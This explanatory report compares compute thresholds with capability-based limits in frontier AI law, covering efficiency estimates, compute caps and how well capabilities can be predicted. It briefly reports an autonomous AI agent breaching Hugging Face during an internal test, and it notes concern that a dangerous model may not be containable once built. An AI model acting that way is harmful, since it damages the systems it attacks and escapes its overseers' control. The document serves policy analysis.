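# Regulating AI by measured capability instead of training compute

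## What is a compute threshold, and what is a capability-based limit?

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which legal duties begin. Most laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, use such a threshold to decide which developers they cover. A capability-based limit is a rule that either takes effect when a model has a certain ability, such as breaking into a computer network without human help, or prohibits models from exceeding a certain level of ability. People favor capability-based limits largely because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed compute threshold becomes a poorer guide to danger.

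### Training, FLOP and inference

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. At the start these numbers are random and the model produces nonsense. During training, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. The work is almost entirely multiplication and addition of numbers with a decimal point, which computer scientists call floating-point numbers. One such arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these steps. (Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. The laws count a total.)

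Developers can estimate a model's total training compute before they begin. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. The factor is six because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the model. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 25,000 chips would take about four and a half months to train it.

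That first large run produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards outputs that score well, such as code that passes its tests. According to the codified text on CounselStack, California's statute adds the computing power used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer to the original total. The count excludes inference, which is the use of the finished model to answer a query or carry out a task, even though a model often performs better when given more computing power per task.

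### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on duties, though it may still train the model. A compute cap is an amount that no developer may exceed. Capability-based limits divide in the same way, since an ability can trigger a duty to report or be prohibited outright.

Sanders and Casar's US bill of September 2026, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would combine a capability limit with a pause on development. It would outlaw systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The summary gives no compute threshold for the pause, but Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts it at 10^25 operations, with penalties of up to 20 years in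 prison for violations. If that report is right, the bill would temporarily ban training above the amount of compute that brings developers extra duties in the European Union.

### The compute thresholds adopted and proposed

Legislators have mostly set compute thresholds at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a survey and critique from August 2026, covers most of the rules that use them.

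| Rule | Training compute | Effect above that amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Notice to the government; reports on security and testing | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with further duties | Enacted |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Enacted |
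| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California | Enacted; amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to California | Enacted |
| Utah HB 286 | 10^26 | Public safety plans, incident reports | Died in the state senate in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Transparency, incident reports, independent verification | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Published frameworks, audits, incident reports | Introduced July 2026; not passed |
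| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25, as reported | Pause in development | In committee |

President Biden's executive order introduced the higher threshold, 10^26 operations. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a developer whose model exceeded it had to notify the government before development, report who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. No model on the market in 2023 had used that much compute. The Center for Data Innovation reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass the threshold, in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

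State laws still use the number, although the order is no longer in force. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's law originally set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and also covered models made by distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted frontier laws. Utah came close to passing a similar law, but the bill failed after the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

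The European rule already depends partly on capability. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it poses systemic risk, which the developer can rebut by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the presumption stands, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broad package covering issues from workforce training to frontier models, which would restrict state AI laws for three years. On 23 July, the two sponsors introduced its revised frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section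 by Section* (2026) confirms that the compute threshold is 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications.

Congress had passed neither text by the start of December. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The changes listed in the roundup do not alter the compute threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted on 26 November that Trahan had published an outline but no new bill text. Obernolte said that House Republicans hope to pass the summer's AI bill before the new, Democratic-led Congress sits on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование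 ИИ* (2026). He may have meant the wider package, since the Vedomosti article mentions a standards centre in the Commerce Department with $100 million a year.

These rules also differ in who may change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with more efficient algorithms and hardware. Under a 2025 federal bill covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official could therefore exempt harmless models that crossed the threshold but could not extend the rule to dangerous models below it, which gains in algorithmic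 efficiency make more likely.

A threshold can also be set in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill of July 2026, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Because cloud prices change, the number of operations that $100 million buys changes from year to year.

### Compute, capability and risk

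A regulator could also try to base the threshold on something closer to the harm itself. Koessler and her co-authors, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish thresholds by what they measure and by the decisions they can support. A compute threshold is a number of operations. A capability threshold is an ability at which a developer must add safety measures before going further. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent rule for AI might bar any model from adding more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars.

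Training compute, capability and risk are loosely linked. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, and some capabilities make harm easier to cause. Harm also depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well their targets have prepared. If a developer keeps one copy of a model on a locked internal server and publishes the weights of another, the two copies have the same training compute and capability but pose very different risks.

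Koessler and colleagues argue that compute, capability and risk thresholds cannot replace one another. A developer knows its training compute before it has a model, so compute is useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but it is too remote from harm to determine whether a model should be released. Capability is a better proxy, and testers can examine it directly once a model exists. In principle, release decisions should be based on estimated risk, but nobody can yet estimate risk reliably. They therefore recommend that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for their decisions and use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds.

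Their case rests on conceptual argument and on practice in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have decades of failure data. They do not show that capability tests are good enough for the job. When they wrote in 2024, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published policies with capability thresholds, but no regulator had adopted such thresholds.

### The five parts of a capability-based limit

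To turn an aim like "no dangerous hacking models" into a rule that someone could apply, lawmakers have to specify what is measured, at what level, by whom, when, and with what consequence. A hypothetical limit on autonomous network attacks might read: *no developer may release a model that, in a government test before release, takes control of a simulated company network without human help in more than one run out of ten.* On each of these points, it compares with California's compute threshold as follows.

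| Part | California's compute threshold | Example limit on network attack |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Operations used in training | Unaided takeover of a simulated company network |
| At what level | More than 10^26 | More than one run in ten |
| By whom | The developer, from its own records | A government testing body |
| When | From the start of training | Before release |
| With what consequence | Transparency and reporting duties | No release |

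The example tests what the model does alone. A different rule could test uplift, meaning how much better people attack networks with the model than with the other tools they have. The two tests can give different results, because a model that loses its way in a long attack may still greatly help a skilled criminal who corrects it. Results also depend on the target, since a network with old software and nobody monitoring it is much easier to attack than one with current software and an active security team.

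A limit such as "takes over the network in one run in ten" means little until the rule also fixes the network's difficulty, for example by the hours a professional would need to take it over. Koessler and colleagues propose that the regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then examine how the model's ability could lead to harm, including who would obtain the model, which networks they would attack, and what the defenders would stop. From this, they estimate the level of ability at which the risk exceeds the acceptable amount. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to disaster and had given less thought to how likely that was, which can produce needlessly strict limits. Because the estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want regulators to consider them when setting the limit but not rely on them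 alone.

A model's capabilities can be tested by its developer or by an outsider. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a high score. An outside tester is more independent but may have less time, less access and less skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A weak test understates what the model can do and makes it look safer than it is. The FRONTIER Act would give part of the work to licensed "independent verification organizations", which would assess the safety frameworks of the largest developers.

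Testing could take place during training on checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through), before the developer's own staff use the model, before release, or again after each substantial modification. A rule that begins at release doesn't cover the earlier stages. The AI Kill Switch Act has this gap. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model.

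Crossing a threshold need not lead to a ban. In the company policies that Koessler and colleagues describe, a developer may proceed above a capability threshold once it has adequate safeguards. Legislators have proposed harsher measures. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks.

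A compute threshold settles most of these points by arithmetic, but with a capability-based limit someone has to decide each one and defend the decision. Legislators can leave some of these decisions to the companies. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, but each large developer would set its own thresholds for judging whether its model has a capability that could pose such a risk.

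## Why does training compute stop tracking danger?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that lawmakers adopted training compute as a proxy for capability because of scaling laws, the regular relationships measured between the compute used to train a model and its performance. But a scaling law holds only for a given set of algorithms and data. When developers improve either one, they can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so new models can fall below a fixed legal threshold that equally capable models once exceeded. Developers can also add ability with little additional training compute by copying a stronger model, training further after the main run, or letting the finished model work longer on each task.

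### Better algorithms and data

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Suppose a developer needed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model last year, and better methods now produce an equally capable model with a third of that, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier rules cover the old model but not the new one.

Some of the gains come from model design. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, which replaced the older long short-term memory network (LSTM) and now underlies nearly all language models. Other gains come from the training data. Developers used to train on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add text written by other models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b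 used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Developers would pursue these savings without any regulation, because computing power costs them money. Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst, bases his criticism on this point in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. US law regulates banks more strictly when they hold more capital, which distorts some decisions, but companies generally still want to grow. No company wants to spend more on computing for the same result, so a compute threshold strengthens an incentive developers already have to use less of it.

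### Distillation, post-training and inference compute

Distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a stronger one, lets a developer build a capable model with much less compute. In an early example, researchers kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT while using about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Researchers normally count only the operations used to train the smaller model, so a distilled model can stay far below a threshold even if the model it copied exceeded it. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it helps developers catch up with the most capable model but not overtake it.

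Post-training improves a model more than its share of the compute would suggest, so counting that compute, as California does, doesn't close the gap between compute and ability. In Epoch AI's review, a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The first reasoning models, which developers trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times more compute. A reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total may therefore perform on such tests like an older type of model trained with 5 × 10^26, but only the older type would fall under California's law. Many people who couldn't train the original model can also make such changes, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the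 first training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Training compute doesn't include inference, the compute used to run a model after it is trained. A user can have a model reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best, to get results that would otherwise require a larger model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites tests in which performance had not levelled off after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The effect has limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more inference. Legislators can't easily add inference to the threshold, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters of chips, which a government that restricts training would already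 be monitoring.

### How fast efficiency rises

Researchers estimate efficiency gains by comparing the performance and training compute of models of different ages. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. This is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, which most writers round to 3. The estimate covers only the first large training run and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. In Epoch AI's review, Ho acknowledges that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

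Later estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta trained several sizes with the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Llama 2 alone implies 4 times a year and Llama 3.1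 alone implies 20, and with statistical error the range runs from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and their colleagues also left out distilled models, which a regulator worried about cheap copies would want to include.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. The author grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks and tracked the least training compute used to reach each score level over time. At the median level, this minimum fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average came to about 60-fold. As a check, the author compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed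 it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls vary widely by score level, from a factor of 2 a year to about 30,000. One reason is that the rate is inflated when the first model to reach a level is inefficient. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute, though nobody had found an equivalent improvement in that week. After a reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* raised this objection, the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model. The weighted average fell to a factor of 44 a year, and the median stayed at 16. The critic still considered the method unreliable, but their forecasts were similar. The critic expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp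 to fall by a factor of about 13 in the year after its release in September 2025, and the author expected a factor of 20.

The catch-up rate matters most to a regulator who wants to stop people from reproducing a known dangerous ability, since they can learn from the models that already have it. The estimates are all rough, because few developers publish their training compute and newer models may score well partly because their developers trained for the tests. Prices suggest a slower rate. The price of a given ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the part due to algorithms is close to the 2024 estimate for training. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability, with post-training included, falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2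 and 50. MIRI's estimate is 20, with a range of 2 to 200. Even at the low end of both ranges, the compute needed halves every year.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates treat efficiency as one multiplier that applies equally to small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by changing individual components of a small transformer, such as the optimizer, and measuring how much compute each version needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, and including published estimates for other techniques brought the total to less than 100. The 2024 study had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

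Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that even an early form of transformer would need about 350 times less compute than an LSTM. A better balance between model size and the amount of data also helped large runs more than small ones. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. If they are right, developers with small budgets have benefited much less from a decade of research than the frontier companies have, and a low compute cap would hold capability down for longer than the headline rates imply.

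The experiments were small, however. They stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so the results for large runs are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. The 2024 study had looked for the same effect in its historical data and found it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. If so, they might turn to methods suited to small runs if a cap forced them to. The result is also hard to reconcile with the catch-up data, in which small recent models match much larger old ones. Distillation and better data, neither of which Gundlach and colleagues tested, may explain the difference.

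### A cap that has to fall

A compute cap meant to hold capability constant has to fall as efficiency rises. A draft treaty by MIRI would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the prohibition cap must fall to 10^24 / g^t FLOP after t years. It reaches the current monitoring threshold when g^t = 100, after ln(100) / ln(g) years.

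| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Years until the cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 × 10^23 | 6.6 |
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.6 |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^22 | 1.7 |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.1 |

A training run of 10^22 FLOP needs very little hardware. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP at full theoretical speed. The same chips would therefore take about a week to perform 10^22, or 18 days at a more realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, so 10^22 would cost about $10,000. It also doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. Barnett, who works at MIRI, expects control over compute to become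 infeasible at some point if efficiency keeps rising, for example once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The table assumes that the rate stays the same as runs get smaller, which Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt. A regulator would also have to choose g. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler favor more research on effective compute, which multiplies the operations in a training run by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. A law could use this measure to adjust for progress automatically. But if one regulator used the low end of Epoch AI's range and another used the high end, their caps would differ by a factor of 25 after one year.

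### Whether a cap slows the research that erodes it

Even a strict cap on training compute would let researchers keep finding many of the more efficient methods that make the cap outdated. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/25,000 of what a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow.

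Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The estimates of compute used to develop each innovation leave out failed experiments and later tests showing that the innovation still helps in large models, so researchers used more compute than was counted. Under a cap, though, they would probably learn to manage with less. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total used to develop them grew by about 2.5 times a year. If that trend continues, Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP in 2028, when a cap at that level might begin to slow research.

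Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. This is compatible with Barnett's data, because a team can invent a method with little compute and still need large training runs to benefit from it, or even to notice how good it is. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, researchers would probably still have many of the same ideas but gain less from some of them. Barnett nevertheless argues in a 2026 paper that governments would probably have to restrict some research directly to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

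### Too many models above the threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep spending more on training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Epoch AI forecasts roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. Both forecasts would be too high if spending on training slowed.

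The Center for Data Innovation considers it a failure of the compute threshold that it would cover more models than the handful lawmakers intended. Audits and reports would then burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and regulators would have less time for the models that do. But training is becoming more efficient, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will be more capable than one trained with as much compute in 2025. If the older model deserved scrutiny because of what it could do, so does the newer one. The rule clearly covers too much only if the models of 2025 prove harmless, or if society has learned to cope with their abilities by 2030.

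Ball sees no good way to update the compute threshold. If regulators raise it along with the largest training runs, the rule will apply only to a few big companies, while smaller developers soon build models with the same abilities using too little compute to be covered. If regulators leave the threshold alone, the rule will eventually cover much of the industry.

### Whether the most capable models still use the most compute

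Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known academic case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. She calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and expects thresholds fixed in law to fail. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beats Falcon 180B. Cohere develops models, so it has an interest in the rules. Its comparison is also weaker than it looks, because 8B and 180B are the models' parameter counts, in billions, and training compute also depends on the amount of text. A small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one.

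Defenders of thresholds can reply that the most capable models have still been those trained with the most compute, so a threshold catches a new danger where it first appears. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) offer good evidence for this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, whether shared across the field or particular to one company. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

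Evidence on newer models weakens the reply. GPT-4.5 was the best model at the end of that dataset, but on the broader capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues it scores 2.09, below the reasoning models o1 (2.28) and o3-mini (2.29). On the same scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Grok 4 scores 2.51, although GPT-5 used only about a fifth as much training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. The most capable model therefore no longer reliably has the most training compute. A threshold well below the largest training runs can still cover all the leading models, but one close to their size may miss the best ones.

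A compute threshold that catches the first model with a dangerous ability can miss later models that reach the same ability with less compute. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, perhaps partly through distillation, and it published its model's weights. If a frontier model acquires a dangerous ability, other developers will probably reproduce it in the same way, and regulators would have to lower the threshold in time to catch their models.

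## Can a model's capabilities be predicted before it is trained?

If regulators could reliably predict a model's abilities from its training plan, they could stop a dangerous model before anyone built it and would have much less need for compute caps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They say they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they chose a compute cap because nobody can confidently predict that before training. MIRI adds that finding out afterwards may be too late, since people may be unable to contain a dangerous system once it exists. A developer could also cross a capability limit by accident, whereas it can calculate its training compute before it starts.

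The strength of this argument depends on when a model could do harm. If a model is dangerous only once criminals can use it, a regulator can wait until training ends, test the model and block its release if necessary. Prediction is essential if the model could cause harm on the developer's own servers, or if someone could steal it before testing is finished. The argument also depends on how much confidence the rule requires. A forecast that is off by several points may be good enough to decide which developers to inspect, but not to guarantee that a model can't help build a weapon.

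### How scaling laws predict loss

The scaling laws that led lawmakers to adopt compute thresholds predict loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the average of −ln(p) over many words, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

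The most widely used scaling law has the form

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. A developer trains a series of small models, measures the loss of each, and finds the values of E, A, B, a and b that fit best. It then inserts the N and D of the large model it plans to train. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the developer can also work out the best balance between parameters and data for a given budget. With that balance, the part of the loss above E falls as a power of compute. If a and b were both 0.3, for example, ten times more compute would remove about 29% of it.

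In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how far a scaling law extends. They fitted it to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on models with up to 268 million. The predictions were accurate, but only after the researchers tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With 4 combinations, they found no scaling law.

Small errors in the fit grew further from the data. Separate samples of training runs gave similar curves near the data but very different values of E, which dominates the prediction for very large models. The researchers ran into this problem when they compared two versions of the transformer. One version stayed better at every scale if they assumed that both had the same E, but the other eventually overtook it if they let E differ. These models are tiny compared with frontier models. Companies can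 afford to fit their scaling laws to much larger models, but they also have to choose how far to trust the curve beyond their data.

MIRI argues that nobody can now use scaling laws to forecast precisely what the whole field will achieve with a given amount of compute, because those laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. A single developer can forecast more easily because it can use the same methods and data for its small models and its large one. A regulator would therefore probably have to get a forecast for a particular model from its developer, along with the results of the small training runs.

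### From loss to a benchmark, and from a benchmark to harm

A regulator can't use loss alone, because nobody knows how low a model's loss must be before it can plan a cyberattack. Someone has to link loss to a benchmark score, and then link that score to what people could do with the model.

Under controlled conditions, a model's loss predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. Research that Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 paper found that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when their sizes and designs differ. But developers often change their training data, which breaks the link.

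Performance on individual tasks is harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined results for 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

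The trends also depended on details of the experiment. Researchers who compare models trained on different data have to measure loss on a common set of text. On a reading-comprehension task, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether that text was web pages or computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's. The 39% figure comes from a single set of experiments and counts only trends that fit a simple curve, so better methods might predict more of the tasks. Even so, a developer can't assume a task is predictable without checking.

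The link between benchmark scores and harm is even weaker. MIRI calls matching a benchmark to real-world ability "notoriously difficult". A model might answer written questions about viruses correctly but be little help to someone who can't work out why their experiment failed. Even a perfect forecast of a model's score would therefore leave it uncertain how much harm the model could do.

### Predicting from other models' scores

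Outsiders who can't see a developer's small training runs can work from published results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) derives scaling laws from about 100 public models, without training any new ones.

They began with the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer has trained in the same way. Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others, so the researchers could summarize all the scores in a few numbers. The first, roughly a weighted average of every benchmark, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%. (A regulator could use the first number as a capability index.)

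Within each family, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. For one such number, S,

S = θ · ln(C) + ν

where C is training compute, and θ and ν describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. The researchers then related S to the score on a harder task with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(βS + α))

The curve is flat at first, rises steeply and levels off near 100%. The constants α and β depend on the task and are the same for every model family, so a forecaster can estimate them from all the available models at once.

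Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, then predicted the scores of 30 larger models much more accurately than they could from training compute alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. In another test, they used a curve fitted to weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions by itself. They held out only the best tenth of the models, so this test had very few to predict.

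The method predicts a difficult ability from easier ones in a model that already exists. To place GPT-4 on the curve, the researchers needed GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, so these tests don't show that anyone can predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. To use the method before training, a developer would have to train smaller models in the same family, estimate θ and ν from their scores, and extrapolate S to the planned amount of compute. The final prediction would then include errors from extrapolating S and from predicting the difficult ability from S.

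### Sudden jumps in ability

A steady improvement in a model can produce a sudden improvement on a long task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, each of which has to succeed, and the model has the same chance of success at every step. Its chance of completing the attack is its success rate per step raised to the power of 50.

| Success per step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
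| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% |

If testers ran the model with 90% success per step through the whole attack 100 times, they would have about a 60% chance of seeing no success at all. They might conclude that the model lacked the ability, although an improvement of nine percentage points per step would let it succeed more often than not. Small errors in forecasting the per-step rate also become large errors for the whole attack. A forecast of 98% per step implies that the attack succeeds 36% of the time, but if the true rate is 97% or 99%, it succeeds 22% or 60% of the time. A single mistake doesn't always end a real attack, since a model can often notice it and try again.

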